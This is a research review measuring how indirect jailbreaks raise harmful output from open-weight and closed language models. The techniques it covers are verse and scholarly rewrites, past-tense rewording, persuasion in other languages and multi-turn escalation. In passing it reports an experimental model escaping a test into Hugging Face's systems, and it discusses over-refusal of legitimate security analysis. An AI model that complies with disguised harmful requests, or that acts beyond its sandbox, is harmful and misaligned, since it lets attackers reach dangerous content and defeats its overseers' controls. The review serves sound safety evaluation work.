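# Indirect jailbreaks of open-weight language models: how much they raise harmful output and how the rise is measured

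## What are open-weight models and indirect jailbreaks?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. A model's weights store what it has learned. They are billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. An open-weight model has weights that its developer has published, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Such models usually refuse plainly harmful requests, but they often answer when someone expresses the same aim indirectly, for example as a story or a series of small steps. A growing body of research measures how often this happens.

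### Publishing the weights

Unlike an open-weight model, a closed model stays on servers that its developer controls. Users send it text through a website or programming interface and get text back, but have no access to the weights. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude are closed. Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies: Kimi from Moonshot, GLM from Z.ai, and the DeepSeek and Qwen series.

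Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists what users gain and what developers give up when a model is open-weight. Users can run the model on private machines without sending any data to its developer, adapt it to a particular job, and build on a version that nobody will later change or withdraw. The developer gives up the safeguards that a closed service relies on, such as monitoring for misuse, banning accounts and fixing weaknesses as they are found.

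A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but existing copies would still work.

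People often call these models "open source". The journalist Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, calls the term imprecise because developers don't usually release their training data or code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Researchers who study jailbreaks can therefore rarely see the examples that taught a model to refuse, even though they can examine all of its weights.

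### How a model learns to refuse

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes a typical course of training that begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in a very large amount of internet text. The model learns grammar and general knowledge this way, along with whatever the text contains about poisons, fraud or malicious software. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing a passage but does not reliably refuse requests of any kind.

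Developers then fine-tune the base model on a much smaller and better set of examples, in which people have written the answers an assistant should give. Next, people compare different answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model on these choices to predict which answers people will prefer. They use its predictions as a reward, adjusting the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

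Refusal training is the part of this later work that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The training examples include such requests, and the model is rewarded for refusing them. This doesn't give the model a list of forbidden subjects or reliably delete what it learned earlier. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. A model that declines to explain something may well still be able to explain it, and how well its refusals hold depends on how well they generalize beyond the training examples.

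Models can also refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal. Hall reports a case in which this hindered an investigation. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts downloadable models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. It then used a Chinese open-weight model. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test of harmful output but would be useless.

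### Direct requests and indirect prompting

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes tests of AI systems, defines a jailbreak in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* as user input "intended to circumvent safety constraints" and so obtain behaviour that the system would otherwise withhold. The definition depends on who supplies the input and what that person intends. A model that gives dangerous advice in reply to an innocent question has therefore not been jailbroken, even though its safety training has failed.

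A direct request states a harmful aim plainly. Indirect prompting hides or reframes that aim, in one message or over several. Suppose a child asks for a biscuit before dinner and a parent says no. Later the child asks whether the biscuits have gone stale and whether somebody should check. The child still wants the biscuit, and a parent who objected only to the wording of the first question will now hand it over.

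Experiments on indirect jailbreaks need to change the framing of a harmful request without changing the request itself. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) took harmful tasks from AILuminate, a set of test prompts that MLCommons maintains, and had each one rewritten as an exercise in interpretation, translation or commentary. Each rewrite had to keep the original goal and type of harm. A prompt that asks for something milder deserves an answer more often, so if the rewriting softened the requests, a rise in answers would reveal nothing about the model's refusals.

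Researchers have described a handful of broad categories:

- Fiction and role-play set the request inside a story or a game, or give the model a character to play.
- Scholarly or literary rewriting presents the harmful aim as an object of study.
- Persuasion offers the model reasons to comply, such as an appeal to its sympathy.
- A change of language moves the request out of the languages that refusal training covered best.
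- Splitting a task divides the aim into parts that look harmless one at a time.
- Gradual escalation opens a conversation on innocent ground and approaches the harmful aim over several messages.

These categories overlap, and not everyone defines them the same way. NIST sorts jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit, which puts role-play and translation under different headings. One of the five methods that Galisai and colleagues tested is both a story and a piece of literary analysis. Two studies that each report a figure for "role-play" may therefore have tested different things.

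### What indirect prompting is not

Indirect prompt injection is a different problem from indirect jailbreaks, despite the similar name. The attacker, usually someone other than the user, plants instructions in a web page or document, and a model that reads it on the user's behalf follows them. The user may never learn that the instructions were there. According to NIST, this is possible because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, with nothing to mark which is which.

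The terms are confusing because "direct" and "indirect" can describe different things. NIST calls every jailbreak that a user types a "direct prompting attack", however elaborate the disguise, because "direct" describes how the text reaches the model. In "indirect prompting", "indirect" describes the wording. A harmful request that a user disguises as theology is therefore an example of indirect prompting that NIST would classify as a direct prompting attack.

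Machine-optimised text is another class of jailbreak. Software searches for a string of characters that makes a model more likely to comply, often by using the weights to calculate which changes to the input will help. The result frequently looks like gibberish. NIST warns that strings found with the help of an open-weight model can also work on closed models, so this research matters to the makers of closed models too. An indirect prompt, by contrast, is written in ordinary language, and a person could recognise its purpose with some effort. It can still be written by a machine, and Galisai and colleagues used a language model to do their rewriting.

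Finally, anyone who holds a copy of the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and then needs no clever wording. Casper and colleagues treat this as a threat on top of jailbreaks, which affect both open and closed models. People still have reason to jailbreak open-weight models, partly because many users never hold the weights. Hall reports that seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were Chinese-built and open-weight. A customer of such a service generally sends text to a copy of the model on someone else's machines, and can change only the text.

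### The terms of a test

In tests of indirect prompting, the judge is the person, classifier or language model that decides whether an answer is harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful goals for which the judge finds the model's answer harmful, under a stated rule for counting attempts. The rise in ASR is the rate under indirect prompting minus the rate for direct requests on the same goals, in percentage points. In a single-turn test, the model receives one message per attempt, while in a multi-turn test each attempt is a conversation.

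MLCommons uses a measure similar to the rise in ASR, called the Resilience Gap. It is the difference between a system's safety score under normal conditions and its score under a standard set of jailbreaks. The same evaluator scores both conditions, so a difference between evaluators can't be mistaken for a change in the model's behavior. The jailbreaks include encoded text as well as role-playing and misdirection, so the gap covers somewhat more than the categories listed above.

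### Who needs the results

The results matter most to a developer before release, because published weights cannot be recalled. A poor result might lead the developer to train the model further or to stage the release, giving a limited group access first. Casper and colleagues count staged release among the safeguards that suit open-weight models.

Closed services commonly use guard models, which are separate classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a guard model alongside the weights, but a company that builds a product on a downloaded copy has to install the guard model and keep it switched on. If the company doesn't, the model's own refusals may be the only protection customers have against harmful answers. MLCommons names finance, healthcare and transport as sectors where a system that users can easily jailbreak may be unfit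 for use.

Governments have begun testing open-weight models. When AISI measured the hacking skills of two of them in mid-2026, the models' safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got around the refusals with little effort. According to the law and policy site Just Security, the US agency NIST has done a preliminary analysis of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The site also discusses proposals to allow Chinese models onto the American market only after they pass safety tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons and escape from human control.

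The urgency depends on how capable the models are, because a weak model may give little useful help even when it answers a harmful request. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were capable. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each leading model's score on an index that combines many capability tests and found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On December 3, 2026, the top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures probably understate the gap to the strongest closed models, including unreleased ones, since laboratories may reach a given score well before they release a model.

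Open-weight models' lag behind closed models looks longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the closed models that had led the field half a year earlier. AISI had tested the previous GLM model and estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

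## How much does rewording a request in a single message raise harmful output?

Rewording a request usually raises harmful output by a lot, but the amount varies widely. The largest recent test found a rise of 51 percentage points across 31 models. In tests that allow one try per request, the change ranged from a rise of more than 70 points for one model to a slight fall for another.

### Literary and scholarly rewriting

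Galisai and colleagues published that largest test, the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, in April 2026. It has 7,047 items and rewrites AILuminate tasks in five styles, which draw on fiction, bureaucratic prose, textual interpretation, theology and memoir. The 31 models tested came from about a dozen companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and Moonshot. Three open-weight models classified each answer, and an answer counted as harmful if at least two labeled it unsafe.

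The direct requests had an ASR of 3.84%, compared with 55.14% for the rewritten ones. Even the least effective of the five styles drew harmful answers 36.83% of the time, more than nine times as often as the direct requests. The most effective did so 64.68% of the time.

Anthropic's models had the lowest rate on rewritten requests, 16.73%, followed by MiniMax's at 29.24%. OpenAI and Qwen were both at about 42%, and several companies were above 65%. Anthropic also had the smallest rise, 14 points. Moonshot had the largest, 72.5 points, which brought its only tested model, Kimi K2.5, to 74.1%. Subtracting each rise from the final rate gives about 1.6% on direct requests for Moonshot and nearly 3% for Anthropic, so Moonshot's model would have looked slightly safer in a test that used only direct requests.

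OpenAI's 42% is an average across its closed and open-weight models, whose rates differed widely. The closed models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini gave harmful answers to 30.2% and 22.5% of the rewritten requests, while the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b did so for 55.6% and 59.5%. Most other open-weight models had even higher rates, including Llama 4 Scout (61.5%), Gemma 4 31B (68.4%), GLM-5.1 (72.3%) and DeepSeek V3.2 (74.5%). But the open-weight Qwen 3.5 27B had a rate of 29.3%, and the highest rate, 81.0%, was for a closed model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

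### Checking the benchmark

The paper has two inconsistencies, neither of which matters much to a rise of this size. First, it gives the overall rate of unsafe answers to the rewritten requests as 55.14% in one place and 55.75% in another, which makes the rise either 51.3 or 51.9 points. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but in the published tables the plain average of the 31 models' rates is 55.75%. The lower figure is probably the share of all answers that the judges marked unsafe, which would differ slightly from that average if some models answered more prompts than others. Second, the list of models includes GPT-5.4-nano, which has no results, and omits MiniMax M2.7, which does.

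The choice of judges is a more serious concern. All three judges, DeepSeek V3.2, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, were also tested, and DeepSeek V3.2 rewrote the requests. A model might judge its own answers leniently, or might more easily recognise a harmful request that it had reworded itself. The results show no obvious leniency, since DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 both had rates of about 74%, well above average, and no judge could decide a case alone. Familiarity with the rewriting can't explain the overall result, because Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large, which had no part in making the benchmark, had higher rates than DeepSeek.

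The judges' instructions probably raised the figures. Each judge saw the answer without the request that had prompted it, and was told to choose "unsafe" when uncertain. A long commentary on an obscure text is harder to classify than a flat refusal, so this rule probably raised the rate for rewritten requests more than the rate for direct ones. How much more is unknown, because Galisai and colleagues don't report how often human raters agreed with the judges. Still, doubtful cases seem unlikely to account for most of a 51-point gap.

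The rewriting both disguised the harmful aim and gave the model an analysis task whose result would resemble an answer to the original request. The benchmark measures the two changes together, so it can't show how much of the rise came from the unfamiliar language and how much from the extra task.

### The same requests in verse

An earlier study from the same research group comes closer to isolating the effect of style. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, had a DeepSeek model turn 1,200 AILuminate prompts into verse. They discarded the poems that no longer fit their original harm category, which were fewer than 1% of the total. They then gave 25 models both versions of every prompt, once each. The ASR rose by 35 points, from 8.08% to 43.07%. The jailbreaks that MLCommons applies to AILuminate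 prompts raised the rate by about 20 points, under a different evaluator.

The study's more widely quoted figure, 62%, is weaker evidence than the result from the 1,200 machine-made poems. It comes from 20 poems that the researchers wrote by hand in English and Italian. They don't give a rate for the same 20 requests in plain prose, so the figure doesn't show how much the poems raised harmful output. With only 20 poems, each one also counts for five percentage points of a model's score.

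Bisconti and colleagues checked their judges against 2,100 human labels on 600 answers. They report strong agreement but give no figure for it. All three judges, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1, were again among the models under test, and DeepSeek R1 also wrote the verse.

Five models appear under the same name in both studies. The table below shows their ASR in percent. The first two columns of figures are from Bisconti and colleagues and the last is from Galisai and colleagues.

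| Model | Direct request | Verse | Literary and scholarly styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 2.27 | 0.60 | 25.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 0.82 | 8.94 | 55.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b (open-weight) | 3.88 | 23.26 | 59.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open-weight) | 5.14 | 43.44 | 63.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout (open-weight) | 11.52 | 49.61 | 61.5 |

The two studies used somewhat different panels of judges, so small differences between the last two columns mean little, but some of the differences are very large. In late 2025, gpt-oss-120b seemed to be one of the more resistant models, giving harmful answers to about one poem in eleven. A few months later it gave harmful answers to more than half of the scholarly rewrites. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer harmful answers to verse than to prose, but it gave them to a quarter of the later study's rewrites. The five models rank in nearly the same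 order in every column. A test in one style may therefore indicate fairly well which models are more resistant, but predict poorly how often any of them will fail in another style.

Model size doesn't seem to reliably predict resistance to verse, although Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models resist it better than larger ones from the same company. GPT-5 fit that pattern, with a failure rate of 6.14% for the full model and 1.47% for the smallest version. But the smaller gpt-oss model failed more than twice as often as the larger one, and in the later benchmark the small Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than both larger Claude models.

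### A change of tense

Putting a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get a model to comply. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, complied with 1% of the direct requests. When each request was reworded in 20 different ways, GPT-4o complied with at least one version of 88% of them. The first rewording alone succeeded for 57% of the requests, which is the figure comparable to the other results in this section.

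The study also covered three small open-weight models and used three judges. The table shows how the ASR changed, in percent, from the direct request to the 20 past-tense attempts.

| Model | GPT-4 as judge | Llama-3 70B as judge | Rule-based judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 to 27 | 0 to 9 | 7 to 32 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 to 74 | 0 to 51 | 3 to 68 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6 to 82 | 5 to 41 | 13 to 70 |

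All three judges' scores showed a rise in harmful output for every model, but their estimates of its size differed, by a factor of two for Phi-3-Mini. Llama-3 8B looks most resistant partly because Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran it with a system prompt that encourages refusals, while they ran the other models with default settings.

The researchers also tried the future tense, which was less effective than the past tense but more effective than direct requests for every model. Its success rate on GPT-4o was 61% over 20 attempts. The past tense also succeeded against OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, at rates of 84% for o1-mini and 78% for o1-preview. These models' answers were often vaguer than those of other models and would have been less useful to an attacker.

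When Andriushchenko and Flammarion retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture that included refusals of past-tense requests, the ASR of past-tense attacks fell from 74% to zero. The retrained model also refused 22% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 3%. With a smaller share of refusals in the mixture, the model refused only 6% of these harmless requests, but 24% of the attacks still worked.

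These models are now old, but later evidence suggests that developers had still not fully fixed this simple and well-publicised weakness by the end of 2025. That August, OpenAI (2025) published safety tests of its own models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, although in one scenario they matched o3 once OpenAI had allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, the Claude models were particularly vulnerable in these tests to requests reworded in the past tense.

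In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (December 2025) tested the closed models GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 60 requests in both English and Hausa about harms familiar in Nigeria, such as local fraud schemes, home-made firearms, exam cheating and election interference. Across the three models, present-tense requests succeeded 60.0% of the time, past-tense requests 84.4% and future-tense requests 42.8%. The 2024 study had instead found that the future tense raised the success rate. The two studies used different requests, models and numbers of attempts, so it isn't clear that the effect of the future tense changed between them.

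The 60% starting rate is unusually high, since the same companies' models refuse nearly all direct requests in the larger studies. The choice of requests may be part of the reason, because models probably answer requests about exam cheating more often than requests about weapons. A 24-point rise from 60% is not directly comparable to GPT-4o's jump from 1% to 57%, even though both come from the same change of tense.

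### Persuasion in Indian languages

High starting rates matter even more in *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers started with 300 harmful questions in ten categories. They used GPT-5.1 to reword each question six ways, each with a different kind of persuasion, such as an appeal to authority or to logic. Google Translate then put the results into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi, for a total of 7,200 prompts. The researchers gave these to five fairly small open-weight models and used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

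For three of the models, they also measured the attack success rate of the plain questions in the same languages. Persuasion raised the rate by an average of 39.1 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 31.6 for Gemma3-4B, but only 11.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, where it lowered the rate in some categories.

Llama's rise was small mainly because it already answered many of the plain questions harmfully. It did so for 27% of them in English, but 52% in Hindi, 57% in Bengali, 61% in Punjabi and 64% in Marathi. Under persuasion it gave harmful answers 69% of the time, not far behind Gemma at 74% and Qwen at 78%, so the small rise doesn't mean that it resisted persuasion. In English, where its starting rate was much lower, persuasion raised the rate by some 40 points to about 67%, the average of Llama's six published rates. Qwen's rise in English, calculated the same way, is also about 40 points.

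Many of the falls have a similar explanation. Llama answered every plain question about political lobbying in Bengali, Hindi and Marathi, so persuasion could not raise those rates and any refusal would lower them. These answers may not count as failures of refusal training. All three models answered over 90% of plain questions about lobbying, even in English, which suggests that their developers had not trained them to refuse such questions.

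Some of the falls look more like errors in the data. On financial advice in Bengali and Hindi, Llama's rate is exactly zero for seven of the twelve combinations of language and type of persuasion, and between 40% and 80% for the other five. Mondal and colleagues don't comment on this. If the zeros are errors, Llama's true average rise is one or two percentage points higher than the published one.

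A low rate in one language may also reflect poor writing in that language. Averaged over all five models, persuasion succeeded 72% of the time in Hindi and 59% in Punjabi. Mondal and colleagues had Gemini rank Qwen's answers to the same prompts in the four languages by how harmful they were. In the two categories they examined, the Punjabi answer was ranked least harmful about 95% of the time. They suspect that models write less well in Punjabi and so give fewer harmful details, without being any more cautious.

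Rewording a request may change its intent. Two people checked the 120 examples that guided GPT-5.1 and found that they kept the original intent. For most of the prompts, the evidence is weaker and comes mostly from checks on samples of the translations. In a persuasive version, a question about how to commit a crime may become one about how the crime usually happens, ostensibly to prevent it. Some answers to the reworded question would be harmless. Past-tense versions raise the same concern, because a question about history is not always a request for instructions.

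### Kinds of harm and starting rates

Rewording raised harmful output for every broad kind of harm that these studies cover, but by different amounts. Putting requests into verse raised the rate of harmful output for privacy violations from 8% to 53%, the largest change in that study. The smallest was for sexual content, from 12% to 37%. In the past-tense study, attacks on most models succeeded almost every time for hacking, fraud and economic harm, and less often for harassment, disinformation and adult content. In *IndicSafeEval*, hate speech had the lowest rate in all four Indian languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests for some kinds of content contain telltale words that are enough to trigger a refusal whatever the grammar. That would also fit the other studies' results for hate speech and sexual content.

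Averages across models can hide large differences between them. Galisai and colleagues grouped harms into three broad risks and found similar average rates of harmful answers: 57.47% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 56.46% for cyber offence and 54.71% for harmful manipulation. On the weapons requests, however, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no harmful answers, while DeepSeek V3.2 gave them 90.7% of the time. The rates for a single model on a single type of harm move in steps of about two percentage points, which implies that each rate is based on fewer than 50 answers. A sample that small is enough to establish a 90-point difference between models, but not a 10-point one.

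The starting rate affects every comparison of rises, because a model that already answers most direct requests has little room to get worse. In the study by Said and Sani, GPT-5.1 answered almost the same share of past-tense requests in English (83%) and Hausa (85%). But it had answered 38% of the present-tense requests in English and 70% in Hausa, so the rise was 45 points in English and only 15 in Hausa. Anyone who saw only the rises would think GPT-5.1 was safer in Hausa.

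## Do longer conversations raise it further?

Attackers usually get harmful output more often from a conversation than from a single message. In Cisco's test of open-weight models, the average ASR was 13% for single messages and 64% for conversations. This 51-point gap doesn't measure the effect of conversation alone, because the two parts of the test used different prompts and allowed different numbers of attempts. An academic experiment that kept the repeated attempts but removed the conversation found a smaller effect of about 25 points.

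### Cisco's test of open-weight models

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Cisco researchers Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models, using one of the products Cisco sells for testing and protecting AI systems. In the single-turn test, they sent each model 1,024 prompts, once each. In the multi-turn test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo acted as the attacker. It pursued 96 harmful aims, using five strategies for each, and adapted its messages to the model's replies over conversations that averaged five to ten turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether each conversation had achieved its aim.

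The table shows the ASR in percent, the difference in percentage points, and the multi-turn rate divided by the single-turn rate.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97 | 92.78 | 70.8 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70 | 87.02 | 70.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70 | 86.18 | 73.5 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07 | 79.65 | 61.6 | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.35 | 54.20 | 47.9 | 8.5 |
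| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42 | 48.36 | 40.9 | 6.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.35 | 39.66 | 33.3 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33 | 25.86 | 10.5 | 1.7 |
| Average | 13.11 | 64.21 | 51.1 | 4.9 |

The five strategies were gradual escalation, splitting the aim into parts, role-play, misleading context, and reframing a request after a refusal. Averaged over the eight models, each had a success rate between 61% and 66%. Success rates varied far more between models. Under role-play, for example, the rate was 92% for Mistral Large-2 and 20% for Gemma. Strategy mattered most for DeepSeek v3.1, whose rates still ranged only from 71% to 87%.

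Chang and colleagues report a total of 499 conversations across all models, which is hard to reconcile with their results. That total would leave about a dozen conversations for each pairing of model and strategy, too few to produce a rate such as 94.78%. The 499 may instead be the number for each model, since 96 aims and five strategies make 480 combinations. Even with about 100 conversations per pairing, a difference of ten percentage points between two strategies could often be due to chance.

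### Checking Cisco's comparison

Chang and colleagues write that multi-turn attacks worked 2 to 10 times as often as single-turn ones, but the ratios in their results run from 1.7 to 8.5. On average, the eight models blocked 87% of single-turn attacks and about 36% of multi-turn ones. A headline on the news site VentureBeat made the gap look larger by comparing the 87% with 8%, which is close to the figure for Mistral Large-2 alone.

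The gap is hard to interpret because Cisco didn't match the goals in the two parts of the test. Chang and colleagues drew the single-turn prompts at random from Cisco's private database. They used a fixed list of 96 goals for the conversations, and they describe no attempt to make the two sets equally difficult. If the 96 goals were easier to achieve, the conversations would have had a higher ASR even if conversation made no difference. The single-turn prompts also included jailbreaks, so the 13% doesn't measure how often direct requests succeed, and that rate might be lower.

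A single-turn attacker also got only one try, while a multi-turn attacker could send several messages and learn from each refusal. If each message had an independent 13% chance of success, an attacker would succeed about half the time with five messages and about three-quarters of the time with ten, so extra tries could in principle explain Cisco's 64% average. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that resending the same prompt may raise the single-turn rate, and they list repeated testing as future work.

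Chang and colleagues credit Gemma's low multi-turn rate to Google's attention to safety, but the model's small size could also explain it. Gemma has only one billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for Qwen3-32B and 70 billion for Llama 3.3, so it may lose track of a long conversation or write answers too poor to count as harmful. Its single-turn ASR was above the average for the eight models, which doesn't suggest unusually strong refusals.

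Cisco's results also vary from one test to another. When Cisco tested gpt-oss-20b again in 2026, it found a single-turn ASR of 14.17% and a multi-turn ASR of 79.59%, each about double the earlier figure. For the larger gpt-oss-120b, the single-turn rate was 7.24% and the multi-turn rate was 61.22%. The multi-turn rates for all four models in the new test are exact fractions of 98, which suggests 98 conversations per model. Chance can't explain a 40-point rise for gpt-oss-20b across that many conversations, so Cisco more likely changed its prompts, its scoring or its way of counting successes. Both tests found a large gap between single messages and conversations, but neither gives a dependable figure for how often gpt-oss-20b fails.

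### Closed models

A second Cisco study found that multi-turn attacks can succeed less often than single-turn prompts. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) sent 2,006 single-turn prompts to each of 15 closed models and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The single-turn and multi-turn ASRs differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight models. The multi-turn ASR was higher for five of them and lower for the other three, all from Amazon's Nova series. The table gives the ASR in percent for some of the models.

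| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2 | 88.3 | +54.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 | +21.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0 | 43.5 | +19.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 | +9.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1 | 7.9 | −26.2 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6 | 28.9 | −34.7 |

An attacker in a conversation can do everything a single-turn attacker can, and then continue. If both parts of the test had used the same aims and equally effective messages, conversations should not have done much worse. The drops for the Nova models therefore suggest that the single-turn prompts exploited weaknesses that the conversations didn't. Conley and Chang say that they chose some prompts for their high success rates, and that their study compares models without trying to establish causes. The same differences between prompts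 could have overstated the gap for some models and understated it for others.

Single-turn results were still a poor predictor of multi-turn results. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 looked almost equally resistant to single messages, but GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate was more than twice Claude's. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models despite failing on a third of the single-turn prompts. Success rates again varied less between strategies than between models. The strategies' average rates ranged from about 20% to 30%, while the most and least resistant models were at least 79 percentage points apart under every strategy.

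Conley and Chang also tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode on and off. With the mode on, the multi-turn ASR was 44.83 points lower and the single-turn ASR was about 10 points lower. The rest of the test stayed the same, so the setting probably explains much of the difference. But this result covers only one model, and reasoning doesn't always protect against jailbreaks. OpenAI's first reasoning models complied with most of the past-tense requests that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried.

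### Extra tries or the conversation itself?

A longer conversation could raise harmful output because each message is another chance to get a harmful answer, and because the earlier messages and replies may make the model more willing to give one. If only the extra chances mattered, an attacker could do just as well by sending the same number of messages in separate conversations.

*SEMA-Auto* (2026) argues that if a test counts a conversation as a success when any of its ten answers is harmful, the fair comparison is with an attacker who sends ten separate messages. A multi-turn method that does worse than this is weaker than simple repetition. The paper therefore counts only the answer to the final message, which gives every method one chance.

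*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports initial experiments at Google in which an attacker model did no better over ten adaptive turns than it would have with ten independent first attempts. The researchers told the attacker which of its earlier attempts had failed, and ran the ten turns 20 times for each of 100 harmful queries. They used the success rate on the first turn to calculate how often ten independent attempts would succeed at least once. The result suggests that the attacker learned little from its failures. It is weaker evidence about whether a long conversation makes the target model more compliant.

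The number of attempts also strongly affects comparisons between multi-turn methods. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested five published methods on four models, including the open-weight Llama-3 8B and 70B, with 159 harmful requests. They first ran each method in its original form, allowing up to 50 exchanges. Then they limited all five to ten exchanges, capped retries and ruled out starting over. Three methods lost 12 to 36 points, depending on the model, while the other two changed by less than eight.

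The choice of judge mattered too. When Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree, one method's ASR on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6%. With both the tighter limits and the three judges, the methods' rates on Llama-3 70B ranged from 17.6% to 63.5%. Some published multi-turn figures are therefore much too high for a fair comparison, but multi-turn attacks can still succeed often under strict conditions. The study had no single-turn group, so it can't show whether separate messages would have worked as well.

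*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared conversations with single messages, using the same harmful aims for both and allowing one attempt at each. The conversations followed scripts written in advance and lasted two to six turns. These conversations succeeded more often than single-turn jailbreaks, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the categories where single messages had worked least well, six-turn conversations raised the ASR by up to 44.8 points.

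However, this comparison favours conversations. Song and colleagues built their collection from conversations that had worked against a set of test models, while a separate program wrote the single messages. Choosing the categories where single messages did worst also makes a large gain more likely. The result supports the view that conversation matters, but the true effect is probably smaller.

Comparing otherwise similar attacks with and without the conversation history gives a better estimate of its effect. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3 8B in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. When the model received the earlier exchanges, 94.0% of harmful requests eventually got an answer with the highest harm score. When it received each message on its own, the rate was 25.5 points lower, at 68.5%. The history clearly helped, but most requests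 also succeeded through repeated single messages.

Li and colleagues also kept the final message fixed and changed what came before it. The model complied less often when they shuffled the earlier parts of the conversation without changing the content, and when they inserted a refusal. Neither change should matter if the model responds only to the latest message. These experiments used only one attack system, which edited the record of the conversation as it went along, so the effect of conversation history in an ordinary chat could be larger or smaller.

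Harmful output also rose in much longer conversations. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) used a simulated user who kept pursuing a harmful request after the model refused. Every model tested became substantially more likely to comply, and safety kept declining in conversations followed to a depth of 101. Over time, a guard model rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe, but the tested models' answers didn't become correspondingly safer. Earlier requests and partial concessions may have still been influencing the answers. The researchers say this may not be the only explanation, because a message that looks safe can still pursue a harmful aim indirectly.

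A successful multi-turn attack may not need all of its messages. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, removed messages from the beginning of successful attacks and replayed the rest in new conversations, with the target model writing new replies. On average, about half of the attacker's messages were enough to get an equally harmful result. For more than half of the successful two-turn attacks, the last message alone was enough.

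These results are consistent with both explanations. Successful five-turn attacks needed about 2.6 messages on average, so the final message alone was often not enough. The attacker may also have needed the discarded messages to work out what to ask later. But each replay gave the model another chance to produce a harmful answer, so some of the shorter versions may have succeeded by luck. Wei and colleagues found that giving failed five-turn attacks another five turns raised the ASR by an average of 8.8 points for one method and 14.2 for another. More tries and a longer history could each have contributed to that rise.

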